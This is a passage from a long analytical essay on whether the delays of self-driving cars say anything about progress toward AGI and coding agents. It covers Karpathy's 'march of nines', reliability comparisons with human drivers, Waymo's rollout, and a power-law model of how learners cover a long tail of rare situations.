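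LeCun would accept much of this, because he wants to give machines prior learning. His new company, AMI, builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works, as a child or an animal does. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he cites the absence of Level 5 cars and domestic robots as proof that language models will not lead to real intelligence. That evidence is indirect, since most of the companies that missed their deadlines were not trying to drive cars with language models.

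The comparison also sets a higher standard than Brooks did. His argument requires only that an AGI be able to drive, whereas LeCun asks that it learn as quickly as a person. Slow learning might hardly matter to a taxi company, which can train a network once and copy it to every car, while each teenager has to learn separately. It is a more serious obstacle for a machine that has to learn many different jobs with little data for each.

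### Driving forecasts as evidence of optimism

A more modest argument treats the delays as evidence about forecasters. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued along these lines in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a few years before robotaxi services spread. She wrote that AI has gone through repeated cycles of confidence and disappointment since the 1950s, and gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of promises that had proved much harder to keep than many people expected. One reason, in her view, is that researchers understand so little about intelligence that they misjudge how far away it is.

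Mitchell traced the overconfidence to several fallacies. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises one as the belief that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that any progress in one domain is progress towards general AI. Another comes from describing programs in human terms. People who say a program "reads" a text may come to believe that it does what a human reader does.

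The point about the continuum also limits what sceptics can infer from the delays. If success at one narrow task is weak evidence about the distance to AGI, failure is too. This objection applies to looser arguments that the delays show slow progress in AI as a whole, but not to Brooks's inequality, because that requires only that general intelligence include driving.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) also used the record of self-driving cars to argue for a late date. It listed the companies that had pulled out and an 81% fall in the valuations of self-driving start-ups over the two years to October 2022. It argued that nobody was better placed to predict success than the companies and investors who had spent about $100 billion on the technology. By that reasoning, their later decisions should count too, and in 2024 Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities.

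Forecasts about AI have also been too pessimistic. Another commenter on Brooks's 2019 post recalled that in 2014 experts had thought a program that could beat the best players of the board game Go was at least ten years away, but it took only two years. Conversation, one of Mitchell's three examples, improved abruptly with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, about a year and a half after her paper. Missed driving deadlines are a good reason to distrust a company's launch date but a poor guide to how wrong the next forecast will be and in which direction.

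## The argument that reliability takes far longer than a demonstration

Some engineers who worked on self-driving cars hold a third view, that deep learning works and companies missed their deadlines because a car that drives well most of the time looks nearly finished when most of the work remains. The best-known of them is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022.

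### Karpathy's march of nines

Around 2013, a friend at Google's self-driving project took Karpathy for a ride of about half an hour on highways and streets in Palo Alto, and nobody had to take over from the car. He concluded that self-driving was imminent. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* quotes him telling the story in June 2025 and adding that, twelve years later, "we haven't actually solved the problem".

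Karpathy explained the delay that October to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. (This time he dated the ride to 2014 "or something like that".) Engineers count the nines in a success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy called progress in driving "a march of nines" and said that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, and there were more to go.

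If a system fails on a fraction *F* of attempts, it has log₁₀(1/*F*) nines, and under Karpathy's rule the total work is proportional to that number. If a product needs five nines, a team whose demonstration works 90% of the time has removed nine-tenths of the failures but done only a fifth of the work. The last nine removes nine failures in every 100,000 attempts and takes as much work as the first.

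The rule also explains why one good ride is weak evidence of reliability. A car that fails on one ride in ten still drives the other nine perfectly, so Karpathy could hardly have told from his half-hour ride in Palo Alto whether the car had one nine of reliability or four.

Karpathy's old pace of two or three nines in five years is one nine every 20 to 30 months. Electrek estimated in June 2025 that Tesla's system drove a few hundred miles between critical disengagements, when the driver has to take over, and would need to drive tens of thousands for true Level 4. That improvement of about a hundredfold, or two nines, would take three to five years at Karpathy's old pace. But even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later ones could take less time, because a company can hire more engineers, buy more computers or find a better method.

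Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's impression. He gave no measurements, did not say whether he was counting nines per mile or per trip, and was unsure how many his own team had gained.

Karpathy also rejected the premise of Patel's question about why self-driving had taken a decade. He dated the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself. He also said the end was not near, meaning self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. By that definition, the gap between demonstration and product is already about 40 years. The gap is six or seven years if measured from Karpathy's ride to the driverless service that Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

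### From cars to coding agents

Karpathy applied the march of nines only to work in which failures do serious harm. He exempted "vibe coding", in which a person asks an AI for a program and pays little attention to the code, because not much depends on the result. He included production software, the code that companies and their customers rely on, because a mistake there can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He thought software engineering might even be harder to automate than driving, since driving is one task among thousands. Patel objected, among other things, that language models already have much of the common sense that car makers had to build for themselves, and Karpathy only partly agreed.

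The same comparison made Karpathy sceptical of forecasts about agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. People in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. He preferred "the decade of agents", meaning that it would take about ten years before a company could use an agent as it would an employee or an intern.

Karpathy mostly cited missing abilities, rather than the march of nines, as his reason for choosing a decade. He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. When Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said that he had watched people make predictions about AI for some 15 years, and that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade". His years at Tesla reinforced that feeling, but he did not derive the number from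 them.

Karpathy's January 2024 essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI* used driving as a model of how AGI might arrive, with partial automation first and full automation spreading gradually from place to place. The march of nines is instead about how long AGI will take to arrive. Both suggest that the transformation won't be sudden, and in the 2025 interview Karpathy still expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that economies have long had. The essay's model may fit software less well than cars, because a robotaxi company has to build more cars to serve more streets at once, whereas a software company can copy a working agent almost instantly. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

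### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. In January 2026 he wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). In February the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By the spring he told an interviewer that he could not remember when he had last corrected one (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). In May he joined the Anthropic team that carries out the main training runs for its Claude models (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

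Karpathy's view changed a lot, but Wiblin (2026) overstates the change in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* by saying that he "completely reversed his view". In October 2025 Karpathy had already called Claude and OpenAI's Codex "extremely impressive" and said that he used them daily. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* notes that in February 2026 he still thought agents needed a person for judgement and oversight. An agent that does most of the work while a programmer supervises is closer to the system Tesla sells its customers than to a robotaxi. Karpathy did not withdraw the march of nines in any of these statements, or give a new date for the end of the decade of agents.

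Even so, such a sudden change seems odd if progress comes in equal, laborious steps. It may have happened because long tasks magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose a programming job takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 13% of such jobs (0.99²⁰⁰). With one more nine, it will finish about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). To the programmer, that single nine turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually works. Whether or not this explains the change in December 2025, Karpathy had not expected the improvement so soon, and the march of nines had not helped him predict it.

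### Average scores and rare disasters

Alyssa Vance had made a more quantitative argument in 2022, when AI was advancing quickly in language and images but self-driving cars seemed stuck. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, she attributed the difference to how researchers measure success. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, measure a model's average performance, but a self-driving car's worst performance has to be as good as a human driver's worst.

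Vance's example of a benchmark was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the best models score about 99.9%. The test has only 10,000 images, and a handful are ambiguous, so researchers cannot use it to measure a much lower error rate. An accuracy of 99.9% is close to perfect for reading digits but would be disastrous for driving, as she showed by estimating how rarely people fail at several kinds of work.

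| Activity | How often it goes wrong | Assumed chances to fail | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | One death per 100 million miles | 100 decisions per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Flying airliners | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
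| Serving at McDonald's without racially abusing a customer | About ten incidents a year, assuming that one in ten makes the news | One per customer, 70 million a day | About 1 in 2.5 billion |

For comparison, Vance cited the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had generated text with 99.997% reliability, or about one failure in 33,000. She estimated that human drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable. She had seen one consequence of such gaps when she worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. The company did not let the language model write anything for customers to hear, and people had to approve every line in advance.

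Vance called her figures rough, and the number of nines depends heavily on the unit. If a driver made one decision per mile instead of 100, the same death rate would give eight nines instead of ten. Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time* counted all crashes in 2021, not only deaths, and found one every 552,983 miles, which is between five and six nines per mile. All these figures describe the same American drivers, so saying that a self-driving car needs another three nines means little without specifying the failure and the distance.

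Readers of the post also objected that most driving decisions are not matters of life and death. A driver who drifts out of lane usually has time to steer back. The death rate is so low partly because people correct their mistakes and partly because engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving. Comparing that rate with a language model's error rate on single pieces of text is therefore unfair to the model. A robotaxi can correct its steering too and benefits from the same roads.

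Another reader suggested that a digit classifier could reach six or seven nines if it declined to classify the most confusing 0.2% of images. Vance doubted that this would be easy for more complicated tasks. Robotaxis use a version of this approach when they stop and request remote assistance.

These objections reduce the gap that Vance calculated but don't refute her main point, because an average score gives very little information about rare disasters. Even finding out how rare they are takes a long time. According to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, Nidhi Kalra and a colleague at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions, to show that they killed fewer people than human drivers do. The lower figure follows from the human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million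 miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be *e* to the power −1.1*m*/10⁸, which falls below 5% only after about 270 million miles. A single death along the way would lengthen the test.

### Safety as a limit on learning

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reason for the wait. They compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data, which engineers use to improve the software again. AlphaZero's loop took a few hours, while the cars' has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limits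 how much a company can expand its testing from one round to the next. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without harming anyone, but no company can responsibly put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

Some faults also appear only once a fleet has grown, so engineers testing one car at a time would miss them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot reserved for them, next to an apartment building, and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

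Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the "capability-reliability gap" and say it has been a major barrier to useful agents. An agent that books travel or answers customers can do far less harm than a car, but its mistakes are still serious enough that a company will hesitate to let it learn by trial and error on real customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor separately expect organisations to be slow to adopt even a finished product wherever mistakes are dangerous, partly because testing misses so much. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. They conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the underlying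 methods improve.

Safety cannot account for the whole delay of more than two decades in driving, because for some of that time computer vision was too poor for the job at any level of risk. The argument also applies only to work that is hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences, as those who make it say. Much programming is different, because an agent can run its code on an isolated computer, fail a thousand tests and try again without hurting anyone. This may be why coding agents improved so quickly in late 2025. Putting the finished code into a bank's payment system is closer to driving, because errors there can do serious harm.

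### A prediction of delay

These arguments have much in common with Marcus's, though they reach different conclusions. Karpathy's description of "different pockets of behavior that need patching" sounds much like the long tail. But he thinks engineers can keep patching until the product is good enough, and Newcomer contrasts Karpathy's expectation of incremental progress with Marcus's belief in fundamental limits. Karpathy said in June 2025 that self-driving was "definitely going to succeed at this point", and Vance was sure that AI would one day match human reliability.

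Both sides would have expected companies to miss their deadlines, so the missed deadlines cannot show which is right. They disagree about how much the cars will improve afterwards. If a car needs a person to intervene once every 1,000 miles, Karpathy's view implies that enough further work will raise that distance to 10,000 miles, and the same amount of work again will raise it to 100,000. Marcus's view implies that the improvement will level off once mainly edge cases are left. Waymo's expansion since 2020 is easier to explain if Karpathy is right.

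His account is also harder to refute, because someone who says there are more nines to go, without saying how many or how long each will take, can be right about almost any date. The decade of agents is a more specific prediction, and it will have been wrong if companies can give agents an employee's whole job well before 2035.

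## The replies: driving was late rather than blocked, and it is unlike language

Some people think robotaxis have refuted the argument from delays, because the cars did arrive, though a few years late. Others think driving was never a good guide to chatbots, whether or not the cars succeeded. These replies are independent, and some people accept one but reject the other.

### Late, not blocked

The "slightly late" post that Marcus attacked in August 2023 is an early version of this reply. It appeared within hours of the decision by California's regulator, CPUC (2023), to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco. Marcus identified the writer only as "one well-known techno-optimist".

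The writer was right that driverless taxis existed. Later that month, the blogger jefftk (2023) counted at least two companies running public taxi services with nobody in the driver's seat, in *State of Generally Available Self-Driving*. But it was a bad time to declare victory. A Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle days after the vote (Interconnects, *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*). The NESS (2023), a sceptics' blog, still described Cruise's taxis as fully driverless on 17 October, and California suspended the company's permits by the end of the month.

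Waymo's record since then supports a better version of the claim. The cars kept improving until Waymo could remove the safety driver, first in one suburb and later in several large cities. Further engineering overcame whatever had delayed them, so the missed deadlines show that people underestimated the work, not that the method had a limit. Marcus can still point to Waymo's remote staff and the fixed constraints in its software.

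In Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped*, Matthew Yglesias argued that public opinion lagged behind the technology. The early hype, and Musk's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" for a limited product, had convinced most people that self-driving cars were ten years away "and always will be", even though anyone in San Francisco or Phoenix could ride in one. In *I was wrong about self-driving*, the newsletter writer 99d gave up the belief that edge cases would stop the technology from becoming good enough, after seeing Waymo test its cars in New York with people at the wheel. This is weak evidence, since companies had run such tests for years before any car managed without a driver.

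The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more careful, partly because he had once been too optimistic himself. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025), he recalls his excitement in May 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. He thought large-scale commercial use was close. In November 2024 he explained to the podcaster Derek Thompson how driverless taxis worked, and said the approach "ends up working pretty well" (Thompson, 2024, *The Self-Driving Revolution Is Real—and It Could Be Spectacular*).

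A 2016 bet gives a rough idea of how late the cars were. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet that driverless taxis would be available in ten US cities by 2023, and lost. Brooks found Waymo in five major cities in 2025 and The Star counted 15 in August 2026, so the tenth came about three years after the bet's deadline. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano argued that the date had depended on too many chance events for anyone to forecast it closely, including the damage the pandemic did to ride-hailing. He thought a 10% chance would have been about as unreasonable a forecast as 60%. An error of three years in a seven-year forecast is ordinary for a new technology, but Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was much further off.

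Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done" and that deployments were "pretty minimal". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that "Waymo works great, and the economics will get there". He estimated that Americans take about 100 million ride-hailing trips a week and 2 billion car trips of all kinds. By those figures, Waymo's 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025 were 0.25% of ride-hailing trips and about one in 8,000 car trips. But they had grown from 100,000 in eight months, and Zvi compared them to Covid-19 in January 2020, when the numbers were still small but about to become large.

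Growth since then has been slower than that comparison suggests. Zvi cited a projection of 1.5 million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November Fortune put the actual number at just over half a million. That is at least double the number 19 months earlier, so the service is still growing, but not as fast as a virus spreads.

Repeated promises may also keep people from recognizing self-driving when it arrives. The programmer Heinemeier Hansson (2025), in *Self-driving is finally happening*, remarked that if you promise people the moon in eight months and deliver it in eight years, most will doubt that it has come. His example was the system that Tesla sells to car owners, where some doubt was still justified because the owner has to supervise it. Self-driving cars have arrived late as Waymo's taxis, but Tesla's customers do not yet have the ones Musk promised them.

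### How language tasks differ from driving

Even if every robotaxi company had closed, defenders of language models could still say that whatever stopped the cars would not stop a chatbot or an agent. Patel put most of the reasons for thinking so to Karpathy, who was using his years at Tesla to predict how agents would progress.

People often say that self-driving took so long because a mistake can kill. Patel said that a person makes a driving mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. (The figures don't match, since an American who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 40 years to drive 400,000.) A coding agent that had to go seven years without a mistake before its release would take a long time to deploy. But Patel added that a catastrophic coding error every seven years would be bad enough, and that an agent constantly writing code would get through seven years' worth of work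 much sooner. Karpathy agreed that such an error was "very easy" to make. He thought the harm from bad software had almost no upper limit, whereas a car crash injures the people at the scene.

The danger of mistakes therefore distinguishes driving from drafting a letter with a chatbot, but not from letting an agent delete a company's records.

A car also has to decide quickly, using a computer that fits inside it. At 30 miles an hour it travels about 13 metres every second, so it would go 130 metres before a network that took ten seconds could respond. Larger networks need more arithmetic for each answer, which limits the size of the one in the car. Patel guessed that the car's network had tens of millions of weights, though he said he had no idea what the companies really used. The version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that he mentioned earlier has 70 billion, roughly a thousand times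 as many. Karpathy thought Patel was broadly right, but he expected some limits on speed in office work too, because companies would need enormous computing power to serve everyone.

If the cars failed because their networks were small, their failures are weak evidence about how a network a thousand times larger would handle an overturned trailer. But lack of time cannot explain every failure. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had already stopped before its software made it pull over.

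Patel's better objection was that a language model already knows a lot before anyone trains it for a particular job. Someone standing in the road and waving traffic round an obstacle is an edge case for a network that has learned only from labelled street scenes, but a model trained on much of the internet should have some idea of what the person wants. Patel said that much of the decade had gone into giving cars reliable perception and this kind of common sense, which developers now got "for free" with language models and similar models that also take in images. Adapting one to a new field would then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but not "a 10-year-long task".

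Karpathy granted that a language model has more general intelligence than a driving system, and that a special-purpose system may be harder to build because it has no general intelligence to draw on. But he was not sure how much a language model could do without further work. Language models still had many gaps, and he did not think developers were getting "magical generalization completely out of the box".

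Karpathy had run into one of these gaps himself. Zvi recounts that Karpathy found coding models of little help while writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot. Karpathy had written his own version of a standard component for spreading training over several processors, and the models kept trying to use the standard one. Zvi had also noticed models repeating mistakes that fit what is common in their training data.

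This closely resembles the failure Marcus describes, and here the model's prior knowledge was part of the problem. The example also predates December 2025, when Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. If newer agents no longer make this mistake, it was a problem that more work could fix rather than a permanent limit.

Car companies can test Patel's idea directly by putting modern models in their cars. If older systems mainly lacked prior knowledge, a newcomer that starts with a modern model should be able to catch up with Waymo quickly. Axios reported in August 2026 that Waymo says more data and smarter models offer no such shortcut. The company has an interest in saying so, since its head start of more than 15 years would be worth much less if such a shortcut existed. A rival that removed its safety drivers in many cities after only two or three years would be good evidence for Patel's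 idea.

Patel also pointed out that every extra robotaxi costs money, while a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users. Karpathy agreed and said that Waymo's service was not yet economical, given the investment and the staff who help remotely.

These costs may explain why robotaxis spread slowly once they worked, but not why they took so long to work. Waymo had access to plenty of cars. In 2018 it arranged to buy up to 62,000 minivans, but in August 2025 it had only about 1,800 cars, by the estimate Brooks cites. Software is easy to copy, but this also has a drawback, because all copies of a model have the same faults and the same mistake can occur in thousands of offices on the same day.

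Regulation does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. Cruise and Waymo did need a vote before they could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, while OpenAI released ChatGPT without seeking approval. But Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix was already commercial in 2020, as jefftk notes, and three years later few other cities had one. Looking back on his bets, Christiano thought that regulation and technology were both mature enough for deployment, but that better technology would have sped it up significantly.

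Karpathy expected AI companies to meet the same kind of resistance as self-driving car companies, from the law, insurers and the public. He asked what the AI equivalent would be of putting a cone on a Waymo, as protesters in San Francisco did to immobilise driverless cars. He also wondered who would be the equivalent of the remote operators, whom customers do not see.

### Whether the older cars used the same method

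These differences all concern the task, but people who expect AGI soon have also argued among themselves about whether the older cars used the same method as language models. In one online exchange, a participant blamed Tesla's difficulties on its sensors. The participant said that Waymo's cars drove themselves, with lidar that made the task easier than the one a human driver solves. Tesla's cameras had such low resolution, the participant said, that using them was like driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. On this view, Tesla's failure was not evidence about neural networks.

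Another participant thought the software explained the delay. Developers train a language model as a single network on huge amounts of data, whereas driving systems of the time consisted of many special-purpose modules joined by hand-written rules of thumb. The participant attributed this design partly to habit and partly to engineers' fear of entrusting everything to one network when they need extreme reliability, and had outstanding bets that cars would match human drivers once companies moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The reply was that Tesla had already moved partway there by replacing several of its vision modules with one large network, and that the remaining modules handled path planning, the easier part.

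If the modules and hand-written rules caused the delays, then the delays count against Marcus's view, because he wants more such rules. But the modules that recognised objects were deep networks trained on examples, so the networks could still be at fault even if the rules were too. Poor sensors do not explain every failure either, since the lidar on the Cruise car that ran into a bus had measured the bus correctly.

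Lee's account to Thompson fits the software explanation better. He said that over the previous three or four years the leading companies had all adopted the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and that their cars now learned far more from recorded driving. Earlier cars had trouble at busy junctions, where each driver's best move depends on everyone else's and there are too many combinations for a programmer to write rules for. A transformer can predict each vehicle's next move much as a language model predicts the next word. Companies found that this worked much better than explicit rules.

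However, the dates fit only loosely. Three or four years before November 2024 is late 2020 or 2021, and Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. Transformers may have helped Waymo expand from a suburb of Phoenix to the middle of San Francisco, but they can hardly explain how its cars first operated without a human driver.

### Accepting one reply without the other

Lee accepts that the cars came late, but he still uses them as a guide to the rest of AI. In January 2025 he wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018", the year of the minivan announcement. The participant who blamed the modules, by contrast, thought the cars had not yet reached human standards but saw this as no reason to doubt language models. Karpathy rejected most of both replies. He thought self-driving was unfinished, and he called it "a very nice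 analogy" for AI in general.

The two replies can conflict. Citing Waymo's success to show what deep learning can do in rare situations treats cars as evidence about AI in general, so it is inconsistent to then dismiss the years of failure because driving is unlike language. Someone using both replies could avoid this by blaming the failures on old methods and crediting the success to new ones, though Waymo's 2020 service is hard to reconcile with that account. They could also leave cars out of the argument and judge agents by their own record.

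### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with whether data can cover the long tail. Waymo (2026) agrees with Marcus that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road". Waymo's engineers therefore use closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts when the simulated car brakes or swerves. In a recording, the other drivers do the same thing whatever the car does, so the car cannot learn the consequences of its actions. Whether simulation is enough depends on how quickly serious surprises become rarer as real and simulated experience accumulates.

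The two sides also disagree about how well robotaxis work now. If robotaxis crash less than human drivers and seldom need help, self-driving was late rather than blocked. If remote staff regularly have to help them in situations they cannot handle, Marcus and Brooks are right to call the success partial. Even complete success would not show what produced it. If it came from larger networks and more data, that would count against Marcus, but if it depended on lidar, detailed maps and hand-written constraints, much of his theory could still be right.

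For language models, the most important question is whether agents have the same problem. If training on more examples makes agents as reliable on unusual versions of a task as on familiar ones, Marcus is wrong to extend the argument from cars to agents, even if he is right about cars.

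## How fast a learner can cover a long tail: a calculation

Marcus wrote that however much data companies use to train their cars, "there's always something new". How much this matters depends on how fast new situations become rarer as data accumulates. If a car met one every 100 miles in its first year and every 100 million miles in its tenth, there would always be something new, but few passengers would ever notice it. We can use a simple model of the long tail to calculate how fast new situations become rarer.

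### From the shape of the tail to the cost of data

Suppose we sort every situation on the road into kinds, such as a cyclist signalling left or a cyclist towing a canoe, and rank the kinds from most common to rarest. Let the *k*th kind have probability *p*ₖ = *C* × *k*^(−*a*), where the constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent *a* sets how quickly the kinds become rare. With *a* = 2, the tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first, but with *a* = 1.25 it is about 18 times rarer, so a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The exponent has to be above 1, because otherwise the probabilities on an endless list would add up to infinity.

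Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out how the simplest possible learner would do on such a list. It memorises the right response to each kind the first time it meets it, and fails on every kind it has not met. Its failure rate after *n* observations is therefore the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen kind, which follows in four steps:

1. The learner fails on kind *k* if that kind is missing from the first *n* observations, which has probability (1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*, and then turns up next, which has probability *p*ₖ. The failure rate is the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)^*n* over all kinds.
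2. The factor (1 − *p*ₖ)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*ₖ). That is almost 0 for kinds much more common than one in *n*, and almost 1 for kinds much rarer. Roughly speaking, the learner has met every kind with a probability above 1/*n* and none of the others.
3. The dividing line falls at the rank *K* where *C* × *K*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, so *K* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*).
4. The probabilities of all the kinds beyond rank *K* add up to about *C* × *K*^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1). Putting in the value of *K* gives a failure rate proportional to *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)).

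With *a* = 2, for example, *C* is about 0.61. After 10,000 observations the learner knows roughly the 78 most common kinds, and the rest add up to about 0.8% (the exact sum is 0.7%). After a million observations it knows about 780 kinds, and the unseen share is a tenth as large. In general, cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 10^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times the data. The last column of the table starts from the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had passed by August 2026.

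| *a* | Unseen share is proportional to | Data for a tenfold cut | Cut from doubling the data | Miles for a tenfold cut, from 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *n*^(−1/2) | 100 times | 29% | 20 billion |
| 1.5 | *n*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 21% | 200 billion |
| 1.25 | *n*^(−1/5) | 100,000 times | 13% | 20 trillion |

This learner is only a lookup table that cannot reason, so it is about as bad as Marcus could claim a learned system to be, yet its failure rate keeps falling as long as data comes in. On an ordinary graph the curve would seem to flatten out, because each further improvement takes much longer than the one before. A fleet whose progress seems to have stalled may therefore be improving slowly and indefinitely, which makes Marcus's prediction of a plateau harder to test than it sounds. But if each improvement takes as much as the table shows, a company's investors might not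 care whether progress has stopped or is only very slow.

The calculation also shows how a fleet can become safer and still produce more strange incidents. The number of kinds it has encountered grows as *n*^(1/*a*). With *a* = 2, a fleet that has driven 100 times as far is one-tenth as likely to encounter something new on any given mile, but it has encountered ten times as many kinds. One would therefore expect a growing fleet to produce more odd news stories even if no mile became more dangerous.

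Philip Koopman, whose account of the overturned trailer Marcus used, made a similar point with simpler numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk for a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up every 100 million miles, the engineers will see each kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up every 100 billion miles, the engineers will see only 1% of them, and fixing those will raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

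The car's failure rate before the test is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how much the test will help. A power-law tail contains both common and rarer surprises. Engineers fix the more common ones early, which makes progress look fast, and then the rarer ones remain. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

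### Estimating what nobody has seen

Without knowing *a*, a company can estimate the chance that its fleet's next event will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events seen. If a fleet has logged 10,000 events, and 300 kinds appear in the log only once, the estimate is 300/10,000, or 3%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

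This works because the next event is in much the same position as an event removed at random from the log. Of the 10,000 logged events, 300 are the only one of their kind, so there is a 3% chance that the removed event's kind appears nowhere else in the log. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error for *n* events is at most about 0.62/*n*, whatever the true probabilities are. For 10,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

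Repeating the estimate as the log grows would show how heavy the tail is. By the time this fleet has logged 100,000 events, the estimate should fall from 3% to about 0.9% if *a* is 2, 1.4% if *a* is 1.5, and 1.9% if *a* is 1.25.

The weak point of the calculation is deciding what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extlends the Good–Turing idea to kinds with too few examples and tests it on wearable motion sensors used to recognise people's activities. One public dataset was first divided into 14 activities. Dividing these by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78 kinds and raised the share of poorly covered situations. With a still finer division, about 95% of what the device would encounter belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

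That 95% depends partly on how finely situations are divided into kinds. With a fine enough division, every moment is unique and the unseen share is 100%, even for a system that works well. A sensible division for a car would group situations that call for the same response, so a bicycle trailer carrying a canoe and one carrying a ladder would count as one kind. But Marcus and his critics disagree about whether a network treats them as one kind.

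### One exposure is rarely enough

Hutter generously assumes that a learner needs to see each kind only once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that needs a fixed number of examples of each kind. If that number is 1,000, the learner needs 1,000 times as much data as Hutter's to reach any given failure rate, but cutting the failure rate tenfold still multiplies the data needed by the same factor.

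The slope does change if rarer kinds need more examples, and *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives a reason to think they might. At each step of training, a network's weights move by the average of the corrections from a batch of examples. If only one example in a million contains anything useful about avoiding a crash, a batch of 1,000 will contain no useful examples 99.9% of the time, and the ordinary examples add noise. Liu and Feng proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the average correction is then at least a million times what it would be if the ordinary examples contributed nothing.

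As a rough reading of this, suppose that a kind half as common as another needs twice as many examples. That halves the exponent in the calculation, so a tenfold cut with *a* = 2 takes 10,000 times the data instead of 100 times. Liu and Feng add that the problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. They report that other events often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios below about a thousand to one.

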